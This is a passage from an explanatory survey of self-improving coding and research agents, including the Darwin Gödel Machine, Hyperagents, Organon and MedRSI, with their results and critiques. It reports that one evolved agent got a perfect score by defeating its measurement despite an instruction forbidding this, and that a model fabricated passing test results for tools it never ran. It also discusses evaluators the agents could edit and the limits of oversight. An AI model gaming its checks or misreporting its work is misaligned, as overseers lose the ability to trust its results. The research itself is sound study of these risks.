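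The results depend heavily on their assumptions. In the simplest version, the agent settles its entire future behaviour in one calculation, so it has no later decisions to trust. In the most realistic version, each self-modification can change only one future decision and cannot trigger further modifications. The agent must also estimate the value of its best future action as accurately as if it already knew which action that was. The researchers compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They call their results mathematical sketches and would like to rebuild them on logical induction. However, updateless decision theory relies on early beliefs to judge what to commit to, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything.

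These theorems also address a narrower question than Schmidhuber's. They give conditions under which an agent would not change how it makes decisions, but no method for recognising a rewrite that would make it more capable.

### Testing in place of proof

Schmidhuber had already built self-modifying learners that relied on measurement. His success-story algorithm periodically checked a learner's changes to itself and undid those that had not led to faster reward since they were made. These learners solved a complex task without proofs. He considered the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory and listed Eurisko among the methods it surpassed. The Darwin Gödel Machine takes its name from his idea but adopts changes based on benchmark results, and MedRSI, a system that makes medical tools, adopts changes after repeated trials.

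With testing, a system can adopt a useful change that nobody can explain or prove to be an improvement. Testing requires no axioms about a trained model's inner workings, and a test on real tasks can expose a false assumption that would go unnoticed in a proof. Löb's theorem is also less of an obstacle, because the system can adopt a new version based on its test results, without a proof that the new version's reasoning is sound.

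The loss is greatest for consequences that take a long time to appear. Schmidhuber pointed out that fully testing a lifelong strategy would take a whole lifetime, so a machine could test only one. Demski and colleagues raise the related difficulty that an agent cannot observe the full effects of a permanent self-modification in any finite time. A proof of a target theorem covers every later change that the present one makes possible, whereas a benchmark covers only its own tasks. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, found a mismatch between coding agents' benchmark scores and their potential for further self-improvement.

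## The Darwin Gödel Machine: proposing the next feature from failed tasks

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced Schmidhuber's demand for proof with benchmark tests. "Darwin" refers to how their coding agent produces variants of its own scaffold, tests them and builds on the survivors.

Researchers Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu, Cong Lu, Robert Lange and Jeff Clune started with a deliberately simple agent. It consisted of a foundation model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two tools. One tool ran commands, and the other could display only whole files and edit them only by overwriting them completely. The foundation model stayed the same throughout a run, so any improvement had to come from the scaffold.

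The Darwin Gödel Machine was run separately on two benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, each task gives the agent the code of a real Python project and an issue, which is a written report of a bug or a missing feature. The agent has to change the code so that it passes tests the agent never sees. Polyglot has smaller exercises in six programming languages, and most exercises involve writing a single file. For Polyglot, OpenAI's o3-mini solved the exercises while Claude still changed the scaffold.

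### Choosing a parent

The system keeps an archive of every version that still works. At each step it draws one or more versions from the archive as parents, and each parent produces a modified child. The chance of drawing a version depends on its weight:

*weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(α − α₀))) × 1 / (1 + n)*

Here α is the version's benchmark score as a fraction, and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. The midpoint α₀ is the score at which the first factor equals one half, and λ sets how steeply that factor rises with the score. Zhang and colleagues set λ to 10 and α₀ to 0.5. A version's chance of selection is its weight divided by the total weight for the archive. Versions with a perfect score cannot be selected.

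A childless agent that scores 50% has a weight of 0.5, while an agent with the same score and four working children has a weight of 0.1. A childless agent that scores 20% has a weight of about 0.05. In an archive of just these three, the system would pick the first about 77% of the time, the second 15% and the third 7%. The formula favours good agents that the system has not explored much, but a poor one always has some chance of being picked.

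Keeping agents that score lower than their parents matters because a useful change may lower the score at first. The best SWE-bench agent had two such ancestors, created at the 4th and 56th iterations. A system that kept only improvements would have discarded both.

### From a failed task to a software issue

After choosing a parent, the program usually picks one of the parent's failed tasks at random. The appendix to Zhang and colleagues' paper shows that a separate model, OpenAI's o1, analysed the parent's logs, although the main text describes the parent as doing this itself. They chose o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available to them at the time, and they saw no fundamental reason why the agent could not diagnose itself.

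For a SWE-bench task, o1 received the parent's code, the log of its failed attempt, the issue it had tried to resolve and the change it had submitted. It then produced five pieces of writing:

1. a summary of what the agent had tried and where it had run into trouble;
2. a list of possible improvements to the agent;
3. a detailed proposal for one of them, which o1 judged would have a high impact;
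4. a suggestion for implementing it in the existing code;
5. a description of the new feature, worded as an issue that a software engineer could work from.

The program passed only the last two to the coding agent, which never saw the failure that had prompted them.

A human-written prompt limited what o1 could propose. It instructed o1 to find one improvement to the agent's general coding ability that would work on any project, not only on the issue in front of it. Where either would do, o1 was to change an existing tool rather than add a new one. The prompt also said that the agent was already good at choosing tools, so o1 should not propose a workflow that forced it to use a particular one. Under these instructions, o1 could propose a better file editor but could not suggest that the system get better at something other than coding.

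On SWE-bench, the designers sometimes chose the target as well. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, describes three goals they wrote beforehand: dealing with attempts that ended without any change to the code, results that varied between attempts, and conversations that had grown too long for the model. The program assigned these goals at random where they applied. By the probabilities Rong He gives, it started from an individual failed task between about 42% and 75% of the time, depending on the parent's record.

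o1 also saw something that the coding agent did not, namely the hidden tests for the failed task and their results. A proposer with that information could write the answers into the next version of the agent. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged this risk. They replied that they had inspected the logs and the modifications by hand and found no sign of memorised answers, and that many of the improvements also helped on other tasks and with other models.

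Their reply deals well with crude copying, because a person reading the code would probably notice a stored answer, and a stored answer would be useless on a different benchmark. It is weaker against subtler help, because hidden tests reveal what a benchmark rewards, and o1 could turn that into advice that looks general. A successor, *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), gave its agents no access to private tests or test results while they were evolving.

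### Building, testing and keeping the child

The parent then reads the issue that o1 wrote and edits its own code to add the feature, which produces a child. Zhang and colleagues expected improvements to compound because improving the agent is a coding task, so a version that gets better at coding should also get better at changing itself.

Testing is expensive, so the program does it in stages. On SWE-bench, every child first attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code at all. If it can, it attempts 50 more. A child attempts a further 140 only if it solved over 40% of the first 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive.

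The Darwin Gödel Machine adds a child to its archive if the child's code runs and it can still edit a project, even if it scores worse than its parent. In the main SWE-bench run, 51.3% of children qualified. The benchmark score later affects how often the system builds on each version.

No reviewer approved the proposals or the finished changes. The researchers monitored the agents' performance and code, imposed time limits, and ran everything in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a program cannot easily affect the rest of the computer. The public code repository for the *Darwin Gödel Machine* carries a warning that its users will be running untrusted code written by a model, which is highly unlikely to be malicious but may still behave destructively. The agents could not edit the archive rules or the formula for choosing parents. A later system did make its proposer editable.

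### The features it added

The best SWE-bench agent inherited six main changes, listed here in the order in which the paper presents them:

1. The agent checks its solution before submitting it. If it has changed nothing, or has changed only test files, it starts again, up to a limit of three attempts.
2. It can view a chosen range of lines in a file.
3. It can replace one specific piece of text in a file, provided that the text appears there exactly once.
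4. If the conversation becomes too long for the model, it summarises the older part and continues.
5. It produces up to three solutions, runs the project's existing tests on each, and has a model choose the best.
6. It shows the model its earlier solutions and their test results before each new attempt, and asks a model to choose only if the top test scores are tied.

This list is a self-generated roadmap, and some of its later steps depend on earlier ones. The fifth, for example, turns the retry loop from the first into a search for the best of several solutions. None of the ideas would surprise an experienced programmer. Three of them address problems covered by the designers' goals (empty answers, varying results and overlong conversations), so people may have supplied more of the direction than the list suggests. The best Polyglot agent also gained repeated attempts, with an analysis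 of the test results after each one.

A good proposal could still be implemented badly. Two versions in the SWE-bench run added finer editing of files. One kept the old overwrite command, added modes for editing by line or by text fragment, and scored 23.3%. The other replaced the old command with the simple text replacement in step 3 and scored 40.5%. Zhang and colleagues use this pair to show how much implementation details matter, but those details may not explain the whole gap, because the better version had already inherited the line viewer from step 2 and the other had not. Even so, the archive let the system try the idea again after a poor first version.

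### Scores, comparisons and cost

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of a 200-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. OpenHands, a human-designed agent and the best open-source one whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced, scored 51.0% on the same tasks. The system had roughly caught up with publicly available expert work, but not with the best commercial agents.

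On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the tasks used during the search and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark gain is more trustworthy. When a search keeps the highest scorer among dozens of agents, some of that agent's lead on the search tasks will be luck. The SWE-bench figure has the same weakness, because the researchers did not run the best agent on the full set.

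Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed or changed, to find out which of them mattered. These are the best scores, with Polyglot measured on the smaller set of tasks:

| System | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: always modify the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
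| Always modify the best version so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Removing the archive lowered the scores most. Without it, one bad change became the starting point for every later change, and the system made almost no progress. When the original agent made every change, the scores still rose a good deal, so much of the gain did not require agents that had improved themselves.

The differences between the larger figures are less certain. Three runs on Polyglot gave similar results, averaging 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but the SWE-bench figure comes from a single run. That run of the full system took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. The version without an archive and the one in which the starting agent made every change each cost about $10,000 for the same 80 iterations. The published comparison does not show how well the two cheaper versions would have done with the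 full system's budget.

The features from the SWE-bench run also helped other foundation models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the 200 tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, they solved 23.0% and 33.0%. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot, although the SWE-bench search never used a Polyglot task. This is good evidence that the system found improvements that are useful beyond one benchmark.

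The Polyglot agent transferred less well. On the full benchmark, it scored 33.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against 32.0% for the starting agent, and 36.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, against 35.6%. Gains of little more than one point hardly support Zhang and colleagues' claim that the improvements generalise across models. On SWE-bench, the Polyglot agent scored 24.5%, up from 20.0%.

### Whether the failures directed the changes

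The design assumes that studying a failure reveals what the agent lacks. Rong He tested this assumption with the public logs of six runs, including runs without an archive and runs in which the starting agent made every change. The program had picked the failed task for each diagnosis at random, so if a diagnosis leads to a change that addresses the failure, the child should solve that task more often than the parent's other failed tasks.

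The children were no more likely to solve the diagnosed task than the parent's other failed tasks. Over 145 changes, they solved the diagnosed task 8.3% of the time and the others 11.6% of the time, a difference that chance could easily explain. If diagnosis had raised the success rate on the diagnosed task by 8 percentage points, the test would have detected it about 89% of the time.

The diagnoses may still have been useful, because the prompt required general improvements, and a change that helps equally with every failure would show no advantage on the one o1 had studied. Early in the SWE-bench run, three different failures from two projects led to the same proposal, to let the editor change a range of lines without rewriting the whole file. That was a sensible response to a crude tool, and almost any failed task might have prompted it. Rong He counters that a change that removes the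 cause of one failure should still fix that failure more often than a randomly chosen one, unless all the failures share that cause. Many of them probably did, because the starting agent was so basic.

In a second analysis, Rong He questioned where the progress came from. In the main SWE-bench run, the average change raised the score by only 1.1 points. A typical change fixed about 7 tasks out of 58 and broke about 6 others. He simulated the search using changes that varied in quality but had an average effect of zero, with the same rules for the archive and for choosing parents. The median highest score across these simulations was 51%, almost exactly the real system's score.

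Selection alone could therefore have produced the rise, with o1 supplying varied changes and later agents building on the archived ones that happened to work. The simulation took its settings from the same runs, so it shows that selection is a sufficient explanation but does not rule out others. This explanation also fits the poor result without an archive. The six steps above may make the process look more purposeful than it was, because they leave out the changes that led nowhere.

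Rong He also found no sign that higher-scoring agents made better changes, which compounding improvement would require. But agents that modified themselves broke their code less often, which left more agents in the archive to choose from. In the SWE-bench runs, 51.3% of children could still edit code when each parent modified itself, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every change.

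Failure feedback can also direct changes outside the Darwin Gödel Machine. Rong He had small language models revise their own written instructions. One of them, Qwen3-4B, repaired a failure 20 percentage points more often when it was shown that failure than when it was shown another of the same kind. A second model's gain was smaller and could be due to chance.

### A benchmark that has worn out

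Newer systems have surpassed the scores from 2025. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) cites results from two successors on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7%, and the Mendel Gödel Machine reached 78.3% there and 93.3% on Polyglot. These systems used different foundation models, so the figures show how much scores have changed but can't isolate the effect of the newer search methods.

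SWE-bench Verified has also lost its value as a test of leading models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that an OpenAI model did not solve consistently. At least 59.4% of these had serious faults, such as tests that rejected correct solutions. Every leading model OpenAI examined could also reproduce a reference solution or specific details of a problem for some tasks, which meant that those tasks had been in its training data. Zhang and colleagues had thought it likely that models had been trained on the benchmark.

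Memorised solutions alone cannot explain the rise from 20.0% to 50.0%, because the agents with those scores used the same model. The faults do make it harder to judge what solving half the tasks shows. OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later reported that leading models had gone from 23.3% to 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks in eight months.

A system that improves against a fixed benchmark cannot detect when the benchmark has stopped being informative. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) names this kind of saturation and exposure to objective hacking as weaknesses of the Darwin Gödel Machine and similar designs. It proposes a system that also searches for better evaluators and adopts a new one only after an independent check.

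### False claims of tool use

Objective hacking appeared when Zhang and colleagues gave the system a different goal. They had noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes claimed to have used a tool when it had not, particularly in long conversations. In one example, it wrote out passing results for six tests it had not run. Sakana AI, a company that took part in the research, adds in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that such false records stayed in the agent's working context. The agent later relied on them and wrongly concluded that its changes had passed.

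The researchers tested in a side experiment whether the system could fix this fault. They ran 150 iterations and scored each version from 0 to 2 on three SWE-bench tasks, with higher scores for avoiding false claims and using tools properly. One version reached 1.67 by legitimate means. Its ancestors had first improved how the agent recorded its tool use, then tried several ways of dealing with false claims.

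Another version got a perfect 2.0 after only two changes by defeating the measurement rather than solving the problem, despite an explicit instruction that ruled out what it did. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agents during self-modification because objective hacking was more frequent when the agents could see them, but hiding them did not prevent it. In the main experiments o1 could read the hidden tests, so the finding that the tests were not exploited depends heavily on the researchers' own inspection of the logs and code.

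Judged by score alone, the cheating version would have been the best in the archive, much as H59 had scored well in Eurisko. Sakana AI says the problem was easy to find because the archive records every change. In this case, a person had to read only two modifications. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could eventually produce code too complex for people to understand, and a complete record would then be much less help.

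## Hyperagents: letting the system rewrite how it makes proposals

People wrote the procedure that the Darwin Gödel Machine used to turn a failed task into a proposal, and the system could not change it. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the system edit this procedure. The team worked largely at Meta and included Jenny Zhang and Jeff Clune, who had helped design the Darwin Gödel Machine.

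The fixed procedure did little harm in coding, because repairing software and improving a coding agent require similar skills. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with poetry, where an agent that learned to write better poems would not necessarily get better at editing its own code. The fixed prompt was designed to improve general coding ability, so someone would have to rewrite it for poetry and for each new subject.

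### A meta agent that can edit itself

Zhang and colleagues divide the system into two parts. The task agent does the work people want, and the meta agent modifies agents and produces new ones. In the office example, the task agent would file the expense claims, and the meta agent would propose and write the exchange-rate tool. A hyperagent is a single program that contains both agents, and the meta agent can edit the whole program, including its own code.

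A program that edits itself doesn't need a separate agent to improve its editor, because the editor is part of what it edits. The alternative is to put another agent above the meta agent to improve it. But if people fix the design of that top agent, the system can improve its meta agent only in ways the design allows. Improving the top agent would require another agent above it, and so on without end. Zhang and colleagues accept that every real system still has a fixed boundary somewhere, such as its hardware or its objective.

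The starting program is simple. It has a foundation model and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The task agent sends each task to the model once and returns the reply. The meta agent's entire instruction is "Modify any part of the codebase at", followed by the location of the code. The program also gives the meta agent the location of earlier evaluation results and the number of iterations left. Neither appears in the printed instruction, so the model presumably had to find them by reading the code.

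The meta agent can change:

- prompts, and the code that extracts an answer from the model's reply
- tools, memory and logging
- error handling and the order in which the program does things
- the number and arrangement of calls to the model, including retries

The system cannot change the evaluator, the task data, the foundation model or the number of iterations. In the main experiments, it also cannot change the rule for choosing parents from the archive. Each iteration has a time limit. Zhang and colleagues kept these parts fixed for safety, to prevent objective hacking and to keep runs comparable. The system can therefore revise how it finds and diagnoses failures and how it proposes and builds remedies, but code written by people tests the results and determines what enters the archive.

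### Coding, paper review and robot training

On Polyglot, with the same models and the same 80 iterations as the Darwin Gödel Machine, the hyperagent's median score over five runs rose from 14.0% to 34.0% on the tasks used in the search, and from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. The older system had reached 38.0% and 30.7%, so scores were only slightly lower without its hand-written coding prompt. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* includes a test with a much newer model, GPT-6 Astra, at low reasoning effort. A hyperagent with a more efficient search method solved 75.0% of unseen tasks from DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, compared with 68.8% for the same model in a standard scaffold.

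The more informative experiments combined two tasks that have little to do with repairing software. In paper review, the agent reads an AI paper and predicts whether a leading conference accepted it. In robot training, it writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements while the robot learns. During the search, the agent wrote reward functions for walking forward. In the final test, it had to write one for raising the robot's body as high as possible, which the robot does best by jumping.

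These are the scores on unseen tasks after 100 iterations, with medians of five runs for the systems that searched:

| System | Paper review | Robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0% | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 71.0% | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, but the first meta agent makes every change | 0.0% | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0% | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0% | 0.0 |
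| Darwin Gödel Machine with a prompt rewritten for these tasks | 59.0% | 0.348 |
| Comparison program or formula written by people | 63.0% | 0.348 |

The rise from 0% to 71.0% overstates how much the system learned about judging papers. Zhang and colleagues point out that the starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. One later version accepted 99% of papers and was still right 49% of the time, so roughly the first 50 points require little more than correctly formatted answers. The system's improvement in judgment is better measured by the rise from about 50% to 71.0%. Some versions listed at zero lower in the table also had successes, since the confidence interval for the version without an archive runs from 0% to 56.0%.

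The most important comparison for the main claim is with the Darwin Gödel Machine after someone had adapted its prompt to the new tasks. Its scores were then close to those of the hyperagents, and chance could explain the difference. Hyperagents could edit their own proposer instead of relying on a person to adapt the prompt, but the experiment doesn't establish that this worked better. The results differed visibly in the robot test, where hyperagents almost always produced a robot that jumped, while the adapted system often produced one that stood as tall as it could and stayed there.

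### Moving the meta agent to a new task

Zhang and colleagues held back a fourth task to test whether the meta agents had become better at improving agents in general. In this task, an agent grades a solution to an olympiad mathematics problem, using a reference solution and marking guidelines, and awards 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. The agent's score is how often its grades match those of human experts.

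The researchers took one hyperagent from each of the five earlier runs, choosing the one whose descendants had improved most within a few generations. Its meta agent then had 50 iterations to produce a good grader and could not change itself. To find out which half of the hyperagent mattered, they sorted its accumulated edits by file and removed the edits to the task agent, the meta agent, or both.

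| Carried over from the earlier runs | Median gain in accuracy | Lowest and highest run |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0 points | 0 and 13 |
| Task agent only | 10 points | 0 and 56 |
| Meta agent only | 62 points | 55 and 66 |
| Both parts | 63 points | 54 and 63 |

The meta agent accounted for nearly all of the benefit in every run. This is good evidence that the system had improved its proposer and that the improvement was not specific to papers or robots. Agents from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing in the same test.

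The size of the gain should be treated with the same caution as before, because the graders also started from zero due to badly formatted answers, and the meta agent in the first row had only its one-line instruction. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the transferred meta agents with an instruction that a person had written for grading. The advantage shrank with time. When the meta agent could keep changing itself for 200 iterations, hyperagents that started with the transferred code reached 64.0% and those that started from scratch reached 61.0%. That difference could be due to chance, so although transfer saved time, it may not have raised the final score.

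In a final test, the system started with ProofAutoGrader, a human-designed grader, and raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. The new version was better at recognising solutions that deserved 1 or 6 points but slightly worse at recognising perfect ones. The system's edits included a target of giving full marks to roughly 30–40% of solutions. That target may suit this benchmark's mix of solutions, but it would bias the grading of a much stronger or weaker set.

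### Choosing its own parents

Zhang and colleagues also ran a trial in which the system could edit the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. The average score across paper review and robot training reached 0.491, compared with 0.428 when the choice stayed random and 0.532 with the human-designed rule. Chance could also explain these differences. The result gives no reason to think that the system can yet write a better rule than the designers did.

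Every run arrived at a variant of the upper confidence bound, a well-known formula that favours options with good results but adds a bonus for those tried only a few times. Later versions added further bonuses, and some explored more when progress stalled. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the added complexity made these rules too sensitive.

### Capabilities nobody asked for

The meta agents also added general-purpose tools to themselves. One wrote a performance tracker that recorded each generation's score and compared recent averages with older ones. Another tool checked whether nearly all of a reviewer's predictions were the same, the fault that had produced the 99% acceptance rate. After the system corrected that fault, accuracy rose from 49% to 63%.

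One such addition, persistent memory, began as a short tool that saves a named, timestamped note in a file that later generations can read. Early on 7 January 2026, a meta agent used it to store a comparison of its best paper reviewers. Generation 55 was right 63% of the time but accepted only 25% of papers, while generation 64 was right 61% of the time and accepted 53%. In the note, the agent proposed combining generation 55's critical reasoning with generation 64's balance.

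Twenty minutes later, the meta agent recorded in a second note that generation 66 had dropped to 52% accuracy and was accepting 94% of papers. It attributed this to an over-correction in generation 65. In a separate file, it traced the problem to phrases in the prompt such as "critical yet fair". Within three minutes it had stored a plan to list explicit grounds for rejection, reject borderline papers by default and aim for 62–64% accuracy. According to Zhang and colleagues, these records informed the changes in generation 67.

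The Darwin Gödel Machine's proposer could not have worked like this, because it studied one failed task at a time and kept no notes. The meta agent's reasoning was still weak in places. With about a hundred papers, the gap between 63% and 61% is two papers and means very little, though the fall to 52% with 94% acceptance was a real fault. Much of the plan also concerned how many papers to accept, and changing that number can raise accuracy without making the system better at judging a particular paper. Zhang and colleagues recognise that the test measures agreement with past decisions rather than the quality of a review, and that the model may have memorised some published outcomes.

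### Whether "emergent" is the right word

Zhang and colleagues describe these additions as emergent because nobody explicitly requested them. The instruction mentions neither memory nor tracking, but the designers had supplied some of what the additions relied on. For example, the program gave one meta agent the number of iterations remaining, and the agent learned to plan around it, making bold changes while more than five were left and only cautious ones in the last two.

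The model's training probably explains much more. Outside the coding experiment, Claude 4.5 Sonnet made the modifications. Score trackers, prompt templates and files of saved notes are common in the software such models learn from, and the upper confidence bound is a textbook formula, so the model did not have to invent them.

Training cannot be the whole explanation, because the same model with the original meta agent gained almost nothing on the grading task in 50 iterations. The accumulated code made the difference. The model probably supplied familiar ideas, and repeated testing and the archive let the useful ones build up. Tools such as memory and tracking help with almost any task, which would also explain why they transferred. Counting how often the model adds them before any selection could help separate the effect of training from that of selection. Until someone does that, it is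 safer to call these additions "unrequested" than "emergent".

### What the results leave open

Zhang and colleagues say that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement", which a system that improves its own method of improvement could in theory achieve. The tasks, models and evaluators stayed fixed, and progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations. They also counted iterations rather than computing power. An evolved agent may call the model more often than its ancestors did, so some of its gain may come from extra computation.

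This concern applies to the whole field. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) cites research in which automatically evolved scaffolds failed to beat simpler ways of using more computation on each task. Some scaffolds also overfit their training tasks, so they did badly on others.

For safety, Zhang and colleagues ran the agents' code in a sandbox with no general internet access, limited its time and memory, and published their logs. They hid the test tasks from the agents, but note that this doesn't prevent objective hacking on the tasks the agents could see. They report that people oversaw the experiments throughout, but the algorithm has no step where a reviewer approves changes. They expect that such systems could eventually change faster than people can audit them, which may make this kind of containment hard or impossible to maintain. They also warn that an agent trained to match human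 decisions will reproduce any bias in those decisions and may amplify it. They think safety will increasingly depend on how faithfully the evaluation reflects what people want.

### Organon: an agent that decides when to revise itself

A hyperagent system modifies an agent at every iteration, whether or not a change is needed. *Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Huawei that decides when to change itself. A single agent works on one problem, such as making a program run faster, and may produce up to 100 candidate solutions. It chooses how many to try before examining the results. It can then continue as before, revise itself or finish. It can also undo a bad revision without losing the solutions and records it has gathered.

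The agent can change more of the system here than in the hyperagent experiments. It can rewrite its rules for choosing parents and keeping candidates, along with its tools, memory, instructions and use of helper agents. It can also rewrite its internal evaluation, the extra tests and measurements it uses to guide the search. The official evaluator and the limit of 100 attempts stay fixed, and the final answer is always the candidate with the highest official score.

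Ahmed and colleagues compared Organon with three other search systems on 21 tasks, using the same main model and the same number of attempts. Organon scored highest on all ten programming-contest problems, where its average score was 20.5% above the nearest competitor's. It also led on three of four tasks in speeding up code for graphics processors, but on only one of three mathematics problems. The agent typically made its first revision after four attempts, and made a median of 11 revisions per run. On seven tasks, nothing it produced before the first revision improved on the starting program.

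Ahmed and colleagues analysed one run per task and do not claim that any particular revision caused the progress that followed. Their records do show how often the agent made mistakes in its own components. In one contest problem, a rule meant to keep the best candidates kept the five weakest. In another, a check for lost progress never reported a loss, because it counted any legal answer as a completed one. The agent found both faults by comparing what the components had done with what they were meant to do. After the repairs, the check found a candidate that had lost twelve completed solutions, and the selection rule restored a discarded candidate that became an ancestor of the winner.

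The agent missed at least one other fault. On a database task, a sign error in one of its rules steered attempts away from making the program faster. The agent still finished with the best official score of the four systems.

### Editable evaluators and oversight

The sign error shows why a fixed official score is not enough for overseeing such a system. The score protects the final choice of solution, but the agent's internal measurements determine which candidates it develops, which it abandons and how it revises itself. Those measurements also produce much of the evidence in the agent's records, so a reviewer who asks why it adopted a change will largely be reading measurements from tools the agent built, and a good final score does not show that those tools worked.

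The agent's own measurement is sometimes more accurate than the official one. In a graphics-processor task called ConvDiv, the official evaluator gave zero to three working programs because it did not detect an indented line of code. The agent tested them another way, found that they produced correct results, and kept programs of this kind available as parents despite their zeros. It later made the code 5.58 times as fast, compared with 3.34 times for the next-best system. But a broken internal test could leave a very similar record, with an official score of zero and a note overriding it. A reviewer would have to run the programs again to find out which test was wrong.

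Editable evaluators also make progress hard to measure. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* notes that a judge adapted to a system's output may become more lenient, so scores can rise even when the system has not changed. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends keeping frozen copies of earlier versions and scoring them with the old evaluator, the new one, and a reference that the system cannot alter.

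Suppose the expense agent handles 80 out of 100 claims correctly, according to its checker. It then revises both its exchange-rate tool and the checker, and the figure rises to 92. If the old tool scores 90 with the new checker, the new tool accounts for only 2 of the 12 extra claims, and the change of checker accounts for the other 10. To learn which checker is right, the office would need some claims that the accounts department had examined by hand.

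The agent also must not be able to change that reference, or it could raise its score by weakening the standard. *L3M* (2026) describes software that runs self-improving agents and uses a separate permission to give someone other than the agent control of the evaluation criteria.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine has a similar safeguard for new evaluators. The system freezes one evaluator for a stretch of the search. A challenger can replace it only by scoring higher on a fixed set of examples with known answers, and the system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator. On DeepSWE, adding an evolving code reviewer to the benchmark's own tests raised the share of unseen tasks solved from 75.0% to 82.1%. For paper review, however, the known answers are past acceptance decisions, so a challenger that copies the reviewers' habits, including their mistakes, will pass the check.

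## MedRSI: turning missed diagnoses into new medical tools

MedRSI, a system that Wu and colleagues introduced in September 2026, analyzes an agent's wrong diagnoses, infers which ability was missing and builds a tool to supply it. Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, which usually worked from a single failed task, it looks for a missing ability behind many failures and prioritizes the most dangerous mistakes. It adopts a tool only after trials on three further groups of patients.

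The designers started with the coding agent OpenHands, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It could search permitted documents, run code and train models, but it had no medical tools. Its two tasks were to detect glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, in photographs of the back of the eye, and heart disease in three-dimensional ultrasound images. In each of 20 rounds, the agent diagnosed 120 glaucoma cases and 60 heart cases from the training data, and the system compared the agent's answers with the correct ones.

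### From "moderately enlarged" to a measurement

Glaucoma tends to enlarge the optic cup, a hollow in the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. In the third round, MedRSI grouped together 27 high-priority failures in which the agent described the cup as "moderately enlarged", even though the true ratio of cup to disc in these eyes varied widely, from 0.42 to 0.81.

MedRSI inferred that the agent lacked a way to measure the cup and would first need to find the edges of the cup and the disc. It therefore proposed a segmentation model, which marks the pixels that belong to each structure. The part of the system that builds tools trained a U-Net, a standard segmentation network, on 600 photographs in which people had already outlined the cup and disc. On the test photographs, the model scored 0.87 for the cup and 0.95 for the disc on the Dice scale, where 1 means perfect overlap with the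 human outlines.

In the next round, MedRSI built a second tool on top of the first. It measures the two outlines and returns the vertical cup-to-disc ratio, along with the outlines and an indication of their quality. Its ratios correlated with the reference values at 0.91. Later the system added a tool that measures the rim of tissue around the cup, and a risk predictor that combines such measurements with features of the image. Nobody set this order in advance, though much of it follows from the task, since a tool cannot calculate the ratio without the outlines.

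Before building anything, MedRSI writes a capability specification, which describes the missing ability precisely enough for the builder to make it. The specification links the failures that prompted it and their likely consequences for patients to the capability that seems to be missing, and turns that capability into technical requirements. For the cup, the requirement was a tool that takes a photograph and returns two outlines.

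MedRSI treats a specification as a hypothesis that the agent will diagnose better with the tool than without it. This could be false because MedRSI misinterpreted the failures, the builder made a poor tool, or the agent doesn't use a good one. The system tests for all three problems at once by adding the tool to a copy of the agent and leaving the copy free to ignore it.

If a tool passes its first test, MedRSI freezes the tool's code, model weights, image preparation, calling instructions and software versions. If the tool is changed later, it counts as a new candidate and restarts the trials, so each result refers to one exact version.

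### Putting dangerous mistakes first

MedRSI can attempt at most six tools per round, so it ranks the failures with a formula:

*q = e × (1 + λc)*

Here *e* is 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a correct one, and *c* is a score for how much harm the error could do. The designers set λ, which controls how much harm counts, to 2. A wrong diagnosis with a *c* of 0.25 therefore has a priority of 1.5, and one with a *c* of 0.75 has a priority of 2.5. A correct diagnosis has a priority of 0. A separately prompted copy of GPT-4o assigns the harm scores using a human-written rubric.

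The system clusters the failures by the capability that seems to be missing, then takes the highest-priority case from each cluster before returning to the rest. This keeps one common type of failure from using up the whole budget.

### Waiting for more patients

MedRSI first tests a new tool on a set of discovery cases. If the tool improves the agent's results at all, it enters an experimental pool. The working agent does not use tools from this pool, so they cannot affect the diagnoses that MedRSI bases its next proposals on.

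The system then tries the frozen tool on three cohorts, or groups of patients, that it did not use to build the tool or to test it the first time. On each cohort it runs the same agent with and without the tool. It adopts the tool if both of these conditions hold:

- the average gain over the three cohorts is more than 0.5 percentage points of balanced accuracy
- the average clinical cost does not rise.

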